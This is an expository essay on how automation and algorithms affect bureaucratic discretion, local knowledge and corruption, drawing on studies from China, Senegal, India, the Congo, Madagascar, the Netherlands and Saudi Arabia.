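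Leaders who receive false figures may know that they are false. A leaked American embassy cable describes Li Keqiang, who later became premier, smiling at the "man-made" GDP figures of Liaoning, the province he was then running. Jiang and Wallace (2017), in *Informal Institutions and Authoritarian Information Systems*, argue that autocracies have both formal and informal channels of information, and that each can partly substitute for the other. A governor might report a flattering growth rate but privately tell a trusted patron the truth. Leaders who replaced that governor with a data feed would lose the private account along with the false figure.

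### Complaints that stopped at the prefecture

Researchers can rarely see what officials decide not to report, because a ministry's archives hold only what reached it. *Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen, 2018) instead draws on emails leaked to the public in December 2014 from the propaganda department of a prefecture in south-central China. A prefecture, called a city above, is the level between province and county. The department's job included monitoring residents' online complaints and reporting them to the province.

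Its staff wrote regular summaries of these complaints. They sent some summaries to provincial leaders and kept others inside the prefecture, so Pan and Chen could compare the two. Between January and November 2014 the department recorded 1,412 complaints, not counting exact duplicates, and sent 590 of them up, or 42 percent. The share was very different when the complaint accused officials of wrongdoing such as embezzlement or violence:

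| Accused | Complaints | Sent to the province | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefecture government | 78 | 17 | 22% |
| Counties with ties to prefecture leaders | 187 | 71 | 38% |
| Other counties | 136 | 68 | 50% |

A county counted as tied if at least two of the prefecture's 14 top party leaders had been born or had worked there. The department sometimes reported one complaint to the province and withheld another that was almost identical. It reported that villagers in one county accused a former party secretary of illegally selling reservoir land, and that a police chief in the same county faced accusations of torture. It withheld complaints that the health insurance office in another county had misused public funds and that street enforcement officers there had beaten residents.

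The gap for the prefecture's own wrongdoing remained after Pan and Chen controlled for other explanations, such as how common the issue was and whether it needed the province's help. The gap between tied and untied counties is less certain, because in their regressions it is statistically significant only at the weak 10 percent level.

Whether a complaint affected a group, one of the study's control variables, matters more for early warning than corruption does. Complaints that affected a group were about 46 percentage points less likely to be passed up than those that affected one person or household. A grievance shared by a whole village is more likely to end in a protest than one person's traffic accident, so the department was filtering out much of what a government worried about unrest would most want to hear. Complaints about protests and other collective action that had already taken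 place were no less likely than others to be passed up, perhaps because the province could also hear of those from the police.

The department sent regular reports of real complaints but left some out. It invented nothing, so it would have been hard to punish. Pan and Chen explain that the prefecture's party leaders, not the provincial propaganda department, decided whether the department's head was promoted, so he had good reason to protect those leaders.

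The study covers one prefecture and one channel, and officials may have told the province more by telephone. But the prefecture does not look unusual. In 45 of the 54 others that Pan and Chen sampled, the prefecture's leaders could also still hope for promotion, while the province's leaders had already reached the highest rank they could expect. Most of the complaints stayed online, on sites the prefecture could not censor, so the province could have found them itself if it had had the staff or software to look.

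### Pollution monitors

Automatic air-quality monitors let the centre collect pollution readings without relying on local officials, who could be embarrassed by high ones. China switched its cities to these monitors on different days. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) made 654 separate comparisons of readings from just before and just after the switches. Changing how a city reports pollution does not make its air dirtier, so a sudden jump in readings at the switch suggests that the earlier figures were too low.

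Reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, rose by 35 percent at once and stayed up. People also searched online more for face masks and air filters, which suggests they had not known how bad the air was. The jump alone doesn't show whether officials had lied or measured poorly, but either way they had been giving the centre a figure that was badly wrong.

Some officials then tampered with the monitoring equipment. In February 2016 a monitoring station in Xi'an moved to the roof of a university building. According to the court ruling published by InforMEA, a database of environmental law, one defendant used the move to get the station's key and memorise the password to its monitors. From March to June he and a colleague repeatedly entered the station and stuffed the samplers with cotton yarn. Another defendant knew what they were doing and asked only that they lower the pollution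 index.

Sixth Tone's *Xian Air Quality Station Accused of Tampering With Sensors* reports that data from the Xi'an station led the national oversight body to suspect foul play. Caixin Global's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi’an Air Pollution Readings* (2018) reports that a court sent seven people to prison for 15 to 22 months. In another district of the same city, the head of the environmental protection bureau got 17 months for altering readings with cotton balls.

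These cases favour automation more than they first appear to, because an official who once only had to write down a lower number now had to break into a station every few days and risk prison. Such tampering would also have to be very common to cancel out a 35 percent rise, and Greenstone and colleagues found that the rise lasted.

### Disease reports in Wuhan

The same approach worked much less well for disease. In early 2003 Chinese officials concealed the spread of SARS, a deadly new form of pneumonia. The government afterwards built an online system that let hospitals report cases of infectious disease directly to the national disease control centre in Beijing, rather than through the district, city and province. Hospitals were also supposed to report pneumonia of unknown cause, since a new disease like SARS would look like that at first.

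In late December 2019 doctors in Wuhan were treating a cluster of patients with pneumonia of unknown cause. On 27 December a respiratory doctor, Zhang Jixian, alerted her hospital, which told the district's disease control office. By 30 December the city's health commission knew of the cases and had sent hospitals an internal notice about them.

But the hospitals had not entered the patients in the national system, as its designers had meant them to. The New York Times reported in March 2020 that the hospitals deferred to local health officials, who withheld the cases. Beijing first learned of the outbreak from internal city documents that somebody leaked online. Local officials then set narrow criteria for counting cases, including a link to a particular seafood market. These criteria hid signs that the virus was spreading from person to person.

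The doctors who had the local knowledge spoke up, and what they said reached the district and the city within days. The software bypassed those offices in transmitting data, but the hospitals still answered to them. A case of pneumonia, unlike a pollution reading, enters the system only when someone decides to fill in the form.

The local officials' silence explains only part of the delay. The national authorities had the leaked notices by the end of December but did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January.

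### Using knowledge without reporting it

Officials who hid what they knew from the centre could still act on it themselves. Local leaders who under-reported their harvests before the famine sometimes kept grain in their villages by doing so, much as Russian communes had protected themselves by hiding land.

A more recent experiment shows that officials respond to local complaints partly to stop them from going further. Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, submitted citizens' requests online to 2,103 Chinese county governments, and about a third responded. Counties responded more often when the message threatened collective action or a complaint to higher levels of government. When officials help a citizen so that she won't go to the province, they act on local knowledge and, if they succeed, keep it from their superiors.

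Local leaders did not always use what they knew, even when lives depended on it. In 1959 many handed over the full grain quota although it left their villages with too little. Some feared punishment, and others believed the government would send grain back when stores ran out. Later, once the government had begun to retreat, the authorities sometimes ignored black-market trade in food and let starving peasants illegally eat unripe crops from the fields. Meng and colleagues credit this forbearance with helping people survive until the next harvest.

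A government that automated local administration would therefore lose far more decisions of this kind, good and bad, than honest reports. Cameras by the bus station would end the vendors' informal permission to trade, but would probably not deprive the centre of a warning. The centre would lose more reports where officials had been willing to talk, such as in private to a patron they trusted, or about wrongdoing in a county where their own superiors had no friends.

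## Discretion as local knowledge and discretion as corruption

Chinese local officials used much of what they knew in their own decisions and reported little of it. Whether a ruler should leave those decisions to an official depends on how much the official knows and how far his aims differ from the ruler's. An official who takes bribes from street vendors may still know the street better than any ministry, so removing him stops his bribe-taking but also loses his knowledge.

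Economists have a simple model of this trade-off, and several field experiments have measured parts of it. Most of the experiments took place in countries with competitive elections, such as Senegal, India and Peru, so they are better evidence of what officials know than of how an autocracy would use that knowledge.

### What a biased official is worth

Suppose the right number of carts for a street is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. The ruler wants every street to have the right number but can't tell from the capital what it is. The local official knows it exactly, but he wants twenty more carts than that because each vendor pays him. The harm from a mistake grows with the square of its size, so twenty carts too many is four times as bad as ten too many.

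Let 1 stand for a hundred carts. The right number is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the official's bias, *b*, is 0.2. The ruler has four options that don't involve a machine.

1. **A fixed rule.** The centre allows 50 carts everywhere. The average squared error is the variance of a uniform distribution of width 1, which is 1/12, or 0.083.
2. **Reports.** The official reports what the street needs and the centre decides. He can't credibly give an exact figure, because if the centre believed him he would add twenty. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel showed that only vague reports are believable in this situation. Here the most he can credibly say is whether the street needs fewer than 10 carts or more than 10, and the centre then allows 5 or 55. If the right number is exactly 10, he wants 30, which is halfway between 5 and 55, so he doesn't care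 which the centre picks. Below 10 he prefers 5 and above 10 he prefers 55, so he has no reason to lie. A range of width *w* comes up with probability *w* and has an average squared error of *w*²/12, so the loss is (0.1³ + 0.9³)/12, or 0.061.
3. **Full delegation.** The official decides, and every street gets twenty carts too many. The loss is 0.2², or 0.040.
4. **Delegation with a cap.** Holmström's *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984) studied what limits a superior should set. The best cap here is 1 − *b*, or 80 carts. On the 60 percent of streets where the right number is below 60, the official still allows twenty too many. On the others he allows 80, while the right number lies anywhere between 60 and 100, so the average squared error is 0.4²/12, or 0.0133. The total is 0.6 × 0.040 + 0.4 × 0.0133, or 0.029. The best cap is 80 because that is the average right number on the streets where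 the cap applies.

A ruler who distrusts his officials can still do better by letting them decide than by collecting their reports and deciding himself. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that delegating beats asking for reports as long as the official's bias is not too large compared with the superior's ignorance. This is because a biased official distorts a report much more than he distorts a decision.

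The ruler's fifth option is a machine that predicts the right number from recorded data. *R*² is the share of the variation between streets that its predictions explain. The machine's loss is the variation left unexplained, (1 − *R*²)/12. Setting this equal to the loss from each other option gives the *R*² at which the machine does equally well.

| Arrangement | Loss when *b* = 0.2 | *R*² a machine needs to do better |
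|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0.083 | above 0 |
| Official reports, centre decides | 0.061 | above 0.27 |
| Full delegation | 0.040 | above 0.52 |
| Delegation with a cap | 0.029 | above 0.65 |

These thresholds depend heavily on the official's bias. If he wanted only ten extra carts, a machine would need an *R*² of about 0.90 to beat delegation with the best cap. If he wanted thirty extra, about 0.35 would be enough. A ruler can therefore gain from quite crude software if his officials are very corrupt, but needs very accurate software if they are fairly honest.

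The model also assumes that the official knows the right number exactly. If he knows only a share *K* of the variation, his ignorance adds (1 − *K*)/12 to the loss under full delegation, and the machine does better whenever *R*² is above *K* − 12*b*². With *K* at 0.7 and the same bias as before, the machine does better once *R*² exceeds 0.22. A machine may therefore be worth having because the ruler's officials are corrupt or because they don't know much, and he may not be able to tell which.

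*R*² can also fall after the officials leave, if they supplied the data. If nobody records that the factory closed or that the market moved to the next street, the machine's predictions get worse. If officials falsified the old records, its *R*² was never as high as it looked. If the machine learned from the officials' own past decisions, it also allows twenty carts too many. Its loss is then *b*² + (1 − *R*²)/12, which is higher than the loss from leaving a fully informed official in charge.

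### Tax audits in Senegal

Until 2017, tax inspectors in Senegal chose which firms to audit, and a manager or committee approved their lists. The inspectors followed some rules of thumb, such as avoiding recently audited firms, but no formula. This discretion allowed them to use what they knew about local firms, but also to avoid auditing their friends.

Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *How to Target Enforcement at Scale*, describe working with the tax administration to select about half of the audits by risk score instead of by inspectors' choice. They merged firms' tax returns with data from customs, state purchasing and trading partners. They then looked for discrepancies between sources, such as a firm declaring lower sales than its imports and state contracts implied, and for anomalies, such as a profit margin far below that of similar firms. They scored each discrepancy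 or anomaly by its size, gave discrepancies more weight because anomalies might only reflect bad management, and added up the results over four years. The firms with the highest scores in each tax centre went onto the audit list alongside those the inspectors had chosen.

The score was an explicit formula rather than a model trained on past cases, because the researchers wanted inspectors to understand it and Senegal had few digitised audit results to train on. They also tried a random forest, a common machine-learning method, and it predicted past evasion about as well as the formula.

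The inspectors' choices turned out better than the score's. In the latest version of its results, *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues 2025) reports that inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out audits selected by the score than those they chose themselves, and that the score-selected audits detected 47 percent less evasion. The score's selections also cost more relative to the evasion they detected, and they did not reduce corruption.

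The size of the gap has changed a good deal between versions. The 2022 draft used partial data and found similar evasion rates under both methods, although inspectors chose larger firms. Another version of the 2025 paper by Bachas and colleagues gave 18 points and 89 percent. The figures of 17 points and 47 percent also appear in *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*, the record of the data and code by Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026). In *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, two World Bank reviewers, Reyes Retana and Smith (2026), reran the code and reproduced every table and figure in the main part of the paper. Their check rules out many calculation errors, but the revision from 89 to 47 percent is still a reason not to rely on the exact figure.

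It is also unclear how much of the gap reflects what inspectors knew. They could tell which cases were not their own from the label "New methods" in the spreadsheets. Their pay and promotion prospects stayed the same, so they could put less effort into those cases. The International Growth Centre, a research organisation, interprets the experiment this way and calls implementation the main bottleneck. If that fully explains the gap, a ruler could close it by disciplining inspectors.

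Two findings suggest that it isn't. Bachas and colleagues estimate that even a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately. In the preliminary results of 2022, the score was better than inspectors at uncovering evasion among firms for which it had outside data, such as customs records, but worse among the others. Such data existed for only about 28 percent of taxpayers. For most firms the score had to rely on the firm's own declarations, while an inspector who specialised in a sector or district might know that a supposedly struggling restaurant was full every night.

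### Property values in Dakar

A second experiment with the same tax administration had the opposite result. Senegal taxes property on the rent it earns or could earn, but most leases in Dakar are informal and owners rarely report sales, so the administration has very little data on prices. Its staff used to visit properties, ask occupants about the rent, and make their own estimate if the answers were missing or implausible.

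Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus Algorithms*, randomised how the administration valued property in 94 neighbourhoods containing more than 41,600 properties. In half of them, staff set the values as before. In the other half, staff recorded eighteen features visible from the street, such as the cladding and the condition of the fence, and an algorithm combined these with location and building size to predict the value. The researchers also tested a simpler algorithm, which they call the pure rule. It used only location, building size and the number of floors, and ignored everything the staff had entered. (The floor counts came from professional assessors, although better satellite images could supply them.)

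To find out which values were most accurate, they hired licensed real estate assessors and compared values for 2,289 properties. The average error, ignoring its direction, was 45 percent smaller with the first algorithm than with staff judgement, and 56 percent smaller with the pure rule. Staff judgement was worst for expensive homes. Staff typically valued the top fifth of properties at 23 percent of the assessors' figure. As a result, these owners faced an effective tax rate of 1.7 percent instead of the legal 8.6 percent, and owners in the cheapest fifth faced a higher rate than they did.

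Knebelmann and colleagues found little sign that bribery explained this, even though rich owners have the most to gain from a low valuation. When they showed staff photographs of two properties, with no owner present and no tax at stake, staff valued the expensive one at 31 percent of its true value on average. In the field, staff undervalued expensive homes whether or not they had met the owner. Only 1 percent of owners reported being asked for a bribe. Most staff probably had little experience of the market for expensive homes, since those who rented paid very low rents.

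The staff also had fewer opportunities for corruption than those in many tax offices, because they neither delivered the bills nor collected the money. The experiment therefore can't show that ignorance matters more than bribery where the same official also delivers the bills and collects the money.

Some of the errors came from sympathy. Staff estimates were about 31 percent lower when the researchers said the owner of a pictured home was retired than when they said he was employed. In a survey, 42 percent of staff disagreed that it was fair to make a retired owner pay. Lipsky thought citizens want this kind of compassion from officials, but retired owners in Dakar were not poorer than other owners, so it mostly did not reach the people who needed it.

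Staff had useful local knowledge about cheap homes. For the cheapest fifth of properties, they typically valued a property at 83 percent of the assessors' figure, while both algorithms put it more than 20 percent too high. They also trailed the algorithms by much less when they had met the owner of a cheap property. Knebelmann and colleagues suggest that a government worried about overtaxing the poor could keep staff judgement for the cheapest fifth and use the pure rule for the rest. But the government would first have to predict which properties are cheap, and it would miss 17 percent of them.

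The experiment also shows that an algorithm can become less accurate when the officials who supply its data make mistakes. On the assessors' data, the version with eighteen extra features was the more accurate of the two, with an *R*² of 0.90 against 0.86. In the field it did worse than the pure rule because staff entered so many features wrongly. They had particular trouble with the type of cladding, which had six categories and took some expertise to identify. Staff had no obvious reason to lie about cladding, so the damage could be greater in a system where officials gain from false entries.

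Both *R*² values are well above 0.65, the threshold for a machine to beat a capped official in the model. The comparison is rough because the *R*² values are for the logarithm of property values, while the model's thresholds assume a uniform distribution. When Knebelmann and colleagues trained algorithms on owners' and tenants' answers instead of the assessors' values, *R*² fell to between 0.33 and 0.58. These algorithms still had smaller typical errors than the staff, as one would expect if the staff knew far less than the model's perfectly informed official.

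Selecting staff better would have helped somewhat. When the researchers ranked staff by accuracy and removed the worst one by one, they had to remove 77 people, or 39 percent, before the remaining staff were no longer significantly worse than the first algorithm. But a government can rank its staff like this only if it already knows the true values. Giving staff a fact sheet on Dakar property prices didn't improve their estimates, and neither did experience in the field.

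### Why inspectors won and valuers lost

The tax inspectors in one experiment were skilled permanent staff who often specialised in a sector or an area, while the property valuers in the other were 268 temporary employees with four days' training. In the model's terms, *K* was probably high for the inspectors and low for the valuers.

The property algorithm also had advantages that the tax risk score lacked. It learned from 4,916 values that licensed assessors had set after seeing each building in a representative sample of the city. Nobody could produce a similar sample of tax evasion, because the state learns whether a firm cheats only if it audits the firm, and sometimes not even then, so the researchers had to choose the weights in the risk score by judgement. Firms also have a reason to hide their sales, which are easier to conceal than a house that is visible by satellite.

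The property algorithm relied on local knowledge. The assessors had already worked in almost all the neighbourhoods, and the government would have sent them to every property if it could have afforded their daily fee, which was ten times what it paid the field staff. The algorithm applied the judgement of a few experts to a whole city. A ruler who wants to repeat this has to find experts who know what properties are worth and have no reason to misstate it, and keep sending them out as prices change.

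Finally, the risk score depended on the inspectors it was meant to improve on, since they had to open the case and find the evasion, whereas the property algorithm's output went straight onto the tax bill. But the algorithm's gains also shrank when people had to act on them. The pure rule raised total assessed tax by 68 percent compared with staff judgement, while the amount owners paid rose by only about 15 percent.

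### When the same person has the knowledge and takes the bribe

A better test of discretion where corruption is a serious problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, though India is a democracy. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator to double inspections at a randomly chosen group of factories. The extra inspections were assigned at random within that group, so officials could not choose where to send them. Compliance improved only slightly, and the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits officials chose.

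The researchers then used a model fitted to the experiment to separate the effect of extra visits from the effect of losing discretion. They estimate that an inspection the regulator assigns reduces pollution three times as much as one assigned at random. Officials concentrated on the factories they suspected most, so half of all factories got less than one visit a year while the dirtiest might get ten. But the regulator's information was poor, and better monitoring would have reduced pollution further. The study shows that officials knew something, because their choices worked better than random assignment. It didn't compare them with software, and a good predictive model might have chosen better.

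*Local Elites as State Capacity* (Balan, Bergeron and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The government randomly assigned neighbourhoods to have property tax collected either by state agents or by city chiefs, local leaders who live in the neighbourhood and know it. Where chiefs collected, the share of owners who paid was 3.2 percentage points higher and revenue was 44 percent higher, but the chiefs also took more bribes. Because the country is authoritarian, the result is more directly relevant to an autocrat.

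The chiefs might have done better because they knew who could pay, or because people trusted or feared them. To separate these explanations, the researchers added a third group of neighbourhoods, where state agents collected the tax but first consulted the chief. The results suggest that the chiefs' advantage came mainly from information. They visited the households that were likely to pay, and were not much better than the agents at persuading a household to pay during a visit.

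This suggests that a chief can pass on some of what he knows in conversation, which is encouraging for a ruler who wants the knowledge without the bribes. But the chiefs in this group had little reason to lie, because the consultation was part of a new experiment. If the government made the consultation permanent, a chief could sell places on the list of people who can't afford to pay. The model predicts that his reports would then become vaguer and less useful.

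Customs officials in Madagascar, which is usually classed as a hybrid regime, kept taking bribes after a computer took over one of their decisions. The rules at the main port required software to assign import declarations to inspectors at random, so that importers could not choose a friendly one. Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption in Customs*, checked whether the assignments were random. With ten inspectors on duty, each should get about a tenth of a given customs broker's declarations, so if one inspector gets half of them, somebody has probably interfered.

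They found many such cases. The suspicious declarations carried a higher risk of tax evasion, yet inspectors cleared them faster and were less likely to call them fraudulent. When an outside body took over the assignments, the original scheme stopped working, but officials found another way to manipulate the process. The researchers estimated the lost revenue at about 3 percent of all taxes collected there, and a small number of inspectors and brokers were involved in most of it.

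The software in Madagascar automated a decision in which local knowledge had little value, since a random draw needs none. Automating it was therefore sensible, even though the automation partly failed. The software also left records that exposed the cheating to anyone who compared them with the results expected by chance, but the officials who controlled the process had the least reason to make that comparison.

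### Automatic permits

Permits vary in how much they depend on an official's judgement, from almost not at all to almost entirely. In 2018, the Chinese city of Shenzhen began granting some applications without any official reviewing them, which it calls *miaopi*, or instant approval. Early examples were household registration for new university graduates, allowances for very old residents and the registration of one-person businesses. Software checks the applicant's details against government databases and issues the approval if they match.

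A machine can decide these cases easily because the rule depends on a degree, an age or an identity number, all of which the state already records, so *R*² is close to 1. An official handling the same application could add little information, would slow it down, and might well ask for a bribe to speed it up. In the model, a ruler should automate such decisions even if his officials are only slightly corrupt.

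Applications that don't match are harder to handle, such as one from a woman of eighty whose identity card shows the wrong year of birth. The software can refuse her, which is simple and prevents officials from selling exceptions, but she then loses the allowance because of a clerk's old mistake. It can instead send her to an official who can look at other evidence, which keeps discretion for the cases where it is most useful, much as Knebelmann and colleagues propose for cheap homes in Dakar. But this also gives people who don't qualify a reason to submit a deliberately confusing application if they know an official they can bribe.

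Automatic approval can also let through a false application whose paperwork is in order. A local official might know that a new trading company's address is an empty plot. Companies that exist only on paper, often to issue false invoices, are a serious problem for tax offices in many countries. Machine learning may be able to find them later, but IGC describes data from an Indian state where it identified such firms accurately without necessarily leading to more enforcement, because the models had learned from indicators that did not match what the law could punish.

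Once software has handled the easy applications, officials are left with the hard ones, and it matters which official gets which case. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, tested this at the environmental enforcement agency of Peru, a democracy. They randomly gave analysts lists of cases drawn up by either managers or an algorithm. According to their entry in a public registry of experiments, analysts finished about 40 percent of cases on time when managers assigned them, and about 5 percentage points fewer when the algorithm did.

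The managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts, and the algorithm ended that practice. This delayed cases but did not make decisions worse, as fines and appeals were unaffected. An agency could partly fix this by recording each analyst's experience and each case's complexity. A much simpler change, suggesting a completion date for each case, raised the share finished on time by about 4 percentage points, mainly among analysts whose managers still chose their cases.

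## How discretion moves from caseworkers to software designers

When software in Shenzhen approves an application instantly, no official reviews it, but someone had to decide beforehand which databases the software would check and what would count as a match. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, argued that automation moves discretion from the officials who handle cases to the people who design the software. Their two case studies come from the Netherlands, a democracy where citizens can easily take the administration to court.

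### A student grant in three stages

Bovens and Zouridis distinguish three kinds of public agency. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials decide each case, and computers at most store the records. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials handle cases through software that makes most of the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, software decides routine cases without an official, and the remaining staff maintain it, answer questions or deal with objections.

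Before the mid-1960s, officials who handled Dutch student grants made choices at almost every step before a superior signed the decision. They judged whether an applicant was gifted enough and poor enough to deserve a grant. If the applicant's father was a shopkeeper who kept poor accounts, the official estimated his income. The official might ring the dean to ask how the student was doing, and might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and decided that the student could pay for his own education.

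The agency's first computers only stored information and printed letters, but automating one step forced the agency to standardise the step before it. To print decisions from a template, it had to sort them into fixed categories. The categories determined which facts it needed, so it could then standardise the application form too. By the early 1980s officials did little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. After a detailed new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided. The shopkeeper's daughter could now reach a person with the power to decide only by lodging a formal objection, though a clerk could still affect the result when he chose how to enter an unclear answer.

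Around 1996 the agency began to do without the clerks as well. Applicants entered their own details, and the system took other data, such as incomes, from the tax authorities. Suppose an applicant's father had a shop that failed last spring, but his latest tax record shows a good year. The choice of which year's income to use matters most to her, and a designer made it before she applied.

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
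|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides a routine case | An official | Software, with an official at the keyboard | Software alone |
| Where a choice remains | Judging the person, estimating missing facts | Entering data, hearing objections | Designing rules and links between databases, hearing objections |
| Most important staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |

Speeding fines changed much faster. Until 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a judge could consider the circumstances. The government then moved traffic offences out of criminal law, and cameras began sending number plates to a central collection agency, whose computers issued fixed fines. Under the new law, a driver who proved that a road sign had been missing could no longer get a lower fine. At first, the agency did not print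 its telephone number on the penalty notice.

### What the designers decide

Laws leave many details open, and software can't run until somebody settles them. If a city automated fines for street vendors, a designer would determine who pays through seemingly technical choices: whether a blanket on the pavement counts as a cart, how many minutes it has to stay there, which licence register to consult, and what happens when the register is out of date.

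The Dutch designers had to interpret the rules on students' travel expenses to turn them into an algorithm, and an administrative court later rejected their interpretation. Bovens and Zouridis conclude that designers now make policy, much as Lipsky said caseworkers did.

A designer's discretion affects more people than a caseworker's. A prejudiced caseworker harms the people who come to his desk, while a badly chosen definition harms everyone who falls under it, in every district. The definition is easier to correct, since one change to the software can fix it everywhere, but somebody has to notice the problem first. The designer is unlikely to notice, because he never meets the applicants. Many of the old grant officials had known their students for years, but the designers who took over their discretion did not have this knowledge.

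An autocrat might accept that loss because a few hundred designers are easier to watch than hundreds of thousands of local officials. But he would face the same principal-agent problem with the designers if they understood the software and he didn't.

Bovens and Zouridis also saw benefits in automation. A caseworker might look out of the window and be influenced by seeing an applicant arrive by car, but software is not influenced in this way. Research they cite also found that decisions followed the law much better when expert systems fully supported them. Most errors arose where the system covered only part of a decision and officials relied on it too heavily. An agency that stops halfway, at the screen-level stage, may therefore get the worst results.

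They limited their argument to agencies that process thousands of similar cases under laws with an if/then structure, and left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. Laws that tell an official to weigh competing interests are much harder to turn into code. Bullock, Hammond and Krier argue in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) that much more capable AI could push agencies further towards the system-level model and might entrench authoritarian practices.

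### Chains of agencies

The original account mostly examined one agency at a time. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens revised it in *Automated Discretion* (2020), using two later Dutch cases, child benefit and income tax, in which agencies pass decisions from one to the next.

When parents register a birth, the municipality's database notifies the agency that pays child benefit. Its software prepares an application, which the parents only have to check. In 2014 software decided 77 percent of these applications. Civil servants handled the rest, either because the system had flagged possible fraud or because the case involved another country and data were missing. The agency then notifies another body, whose computers start preparing an application for a means-tested supplement.

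For income tax, employers' software supplies the wage data and the tax authority fills in the return. Computers decide about 90 percent of some 11 million returns a year. The resulting income figure also becomes the citizen's official income in a national database, which other agencies use for means tests. A mistake in an employer's records can therefore cause someone to lose a benefit from an office that has never dealt with the employer.

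Such mistakes are hard to undo. Once staff have entered a decision in a database as a code, they sometimes can't delete the code, even after the agency has withdrawn the decision, and can only add a note that the code is wrong.

The later cases also cast doubt on one of the remedies proposed in 2002, publishing the decision rules so that citizens could check them. Zouridis and colleagues found the rules virtually untraceable in both agencies. Programmers had added to old software for years and built some of the rules into the online forms, so even IT experts could not separate the rules from the rest of the process.

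The designers' freedom seems to have grown. At the agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of developers works in a separate building and suggests improvements to the software. Managers have to approve these, but the developers largely determine which changes managers consider. Data analysts have gained influence too. They look for patterns that suggest fraud, and when an agency adopts their results, they help determine which cases officials see.

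### How officials keep some discretion

Several studies dispute the idea that front-line officials simply lose the discretion that designers gain. De Boer and Raaphorst (2021), in *Automation and discretion*, surveyed 549 Dutch food and product safety inspectors. Inspectors who worked with automated decision support felt less free and applied rules more rigidly, as the researchers expected, but they also took more account of others' opinions, such as those of fellow inspectors, when the researchers had expected them to take less. The researchers had also expected the loss of perceived freedom to explain how inspectors enforced rules and treated others' views, but it explained neither difference. Because this was a survey and not an experiment, the inspectors who used more automation may have differed from the others to begin with.

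Goldsmith and Yang (2025) argue in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* that AI redistributes discretion across the levels of an organisation rather than simply reducing or increasing it. One of their examples is a Spanish regional government's system that warns of irregularities in public purchasing. Civil servants can interpret or override its alerts, so they keep the final judgement on any contract it flags. But the alerts' designers strongly influence which contracts civil servants look at, the kind of power Zouridis and colleagues attribute to analysts.

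Goldsmith and Yang also cite a study of Dutch subsidies by Jorna and Wagenaar, in which the monitoring system recorded social workers' decisions but not how much discretion they had used. This matters to a ruler who hopes to see what his officials are doing through software. If an official enters the facts that produce the result she wants, the system will record that she followed the rule.

### Exceptions in a Saudi office

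The closest test in an autocracy comes from Saudi Arabia. For *The endurance of the pre-bureaucratic and eGovernment hybridity at the street-level*, Alshallaqi (2019) observed and interviewed staff at an agency that issues official documents, called the Department of Citizens' Affairs in the study. The department had moved most requests online and barred staff from accepting those requests on paper except in special cases.

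One supervisor said the online system had taken over about 80 percent of the roughly 300 documents his staff used to process each day. This gave him time to check each employee's work and to take discretion away from them. Any case that required bending a rule now went to a department head. Much of the discretion that counter staff lost had gone to supervisors and directors rather than to software designers.

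Supervisors could not process cases from their own accounts, so they wrote an "exception note" telling an employee to go ahead. The employee filed the note for protection. Monitoring staff who later found that the employee had broken a rule ignored the breach if it was not serious and there was a note.

Staff used these notes for both favouritism and compassion. Favours through personal connections are common enough in the region to have a name, *wasta*. A tribal chief's son had no online account and did not want one, but the supervisor knew his father, so the son left with a new document in about 15 minutes, while online applicants usually waited two to five days. A man in his seventies arrived with paper forms that the department no longer accepted. He had never heard of the online system and had just paid a private agent 30 riyals to fill in the forms, so a deputy supervisor took pity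 on him and signed them.

The designers were trying to reduce the role of officials, but their choices also created new discretion at the counter. For security, they made the system reject anyone whose first and last names matched those of a wanted person, a rule that produced many false positives. The rejection message told people to visit an office but did not explain why. An employee there compared the two identities by hand, which the software could easily have done, and issued the document if the applicant was not the wanted person.

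In a later article, *The complexities of digitization and street-level discretion* (2024), Alshallaqi argues more generally that system-level and street-level discretion shape each other rather than one displacing the other. The Saudi study supports this, but it covers only one department, so it can't show how common such arrangements are.

### Correcting bad code without courts or elections

Bovens and Zouridis relied on constitutional remedies to control the designers. They wanted the rules to be published, parliament to review the software before a new law took effect, and an audit office or separate supervisor to inspect it afterwards. They also proposed hardship clauses, which let citizens ask for an exception when the rules produce an unjust result, and citizen panels to help improve the software.

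An autocrat could adopt some checks on administrative software without giving up much power. He could order an internal audit, or let trusted officials grant exceptions for hardship. He is less likely to accept a court that can overrule his software, as a Dutch court did over travel expenses, or a parliament that can embarrass his ministers. Zouridis and colleagues found that political control over IT was quite limited even in the Netherlands.

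A bad design can persist when people with influence have a way around it, as happened in the Saudi department. Applicants had to pay the equivalent of £5 or £6 for postal delivery, but they still had to collect their documents from a mail office because the postal service did not deliver to their homes. Many tried to find someone inside the department who would exempt them. Those who succeeded had little reason to press for change, while those without connections had to pay. The favours rarely led to legal complaints because people felt bound not to harm someone who had helped them.

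Yu and Creemers write in *Automating Governance and Data-Driven Scoring in China* that the Chinese government hopes automation will reduce local officials' discretion, and with it corruption. They note that official texts often contrast "rule of law" with "rule of man", which suggests that the leadership wants to reduce human inconsistency more than it wants to put legal limits on the state. Such limits would protect people from mistakes by designers, including whoever set the criteria for the COVID-19 health codes.

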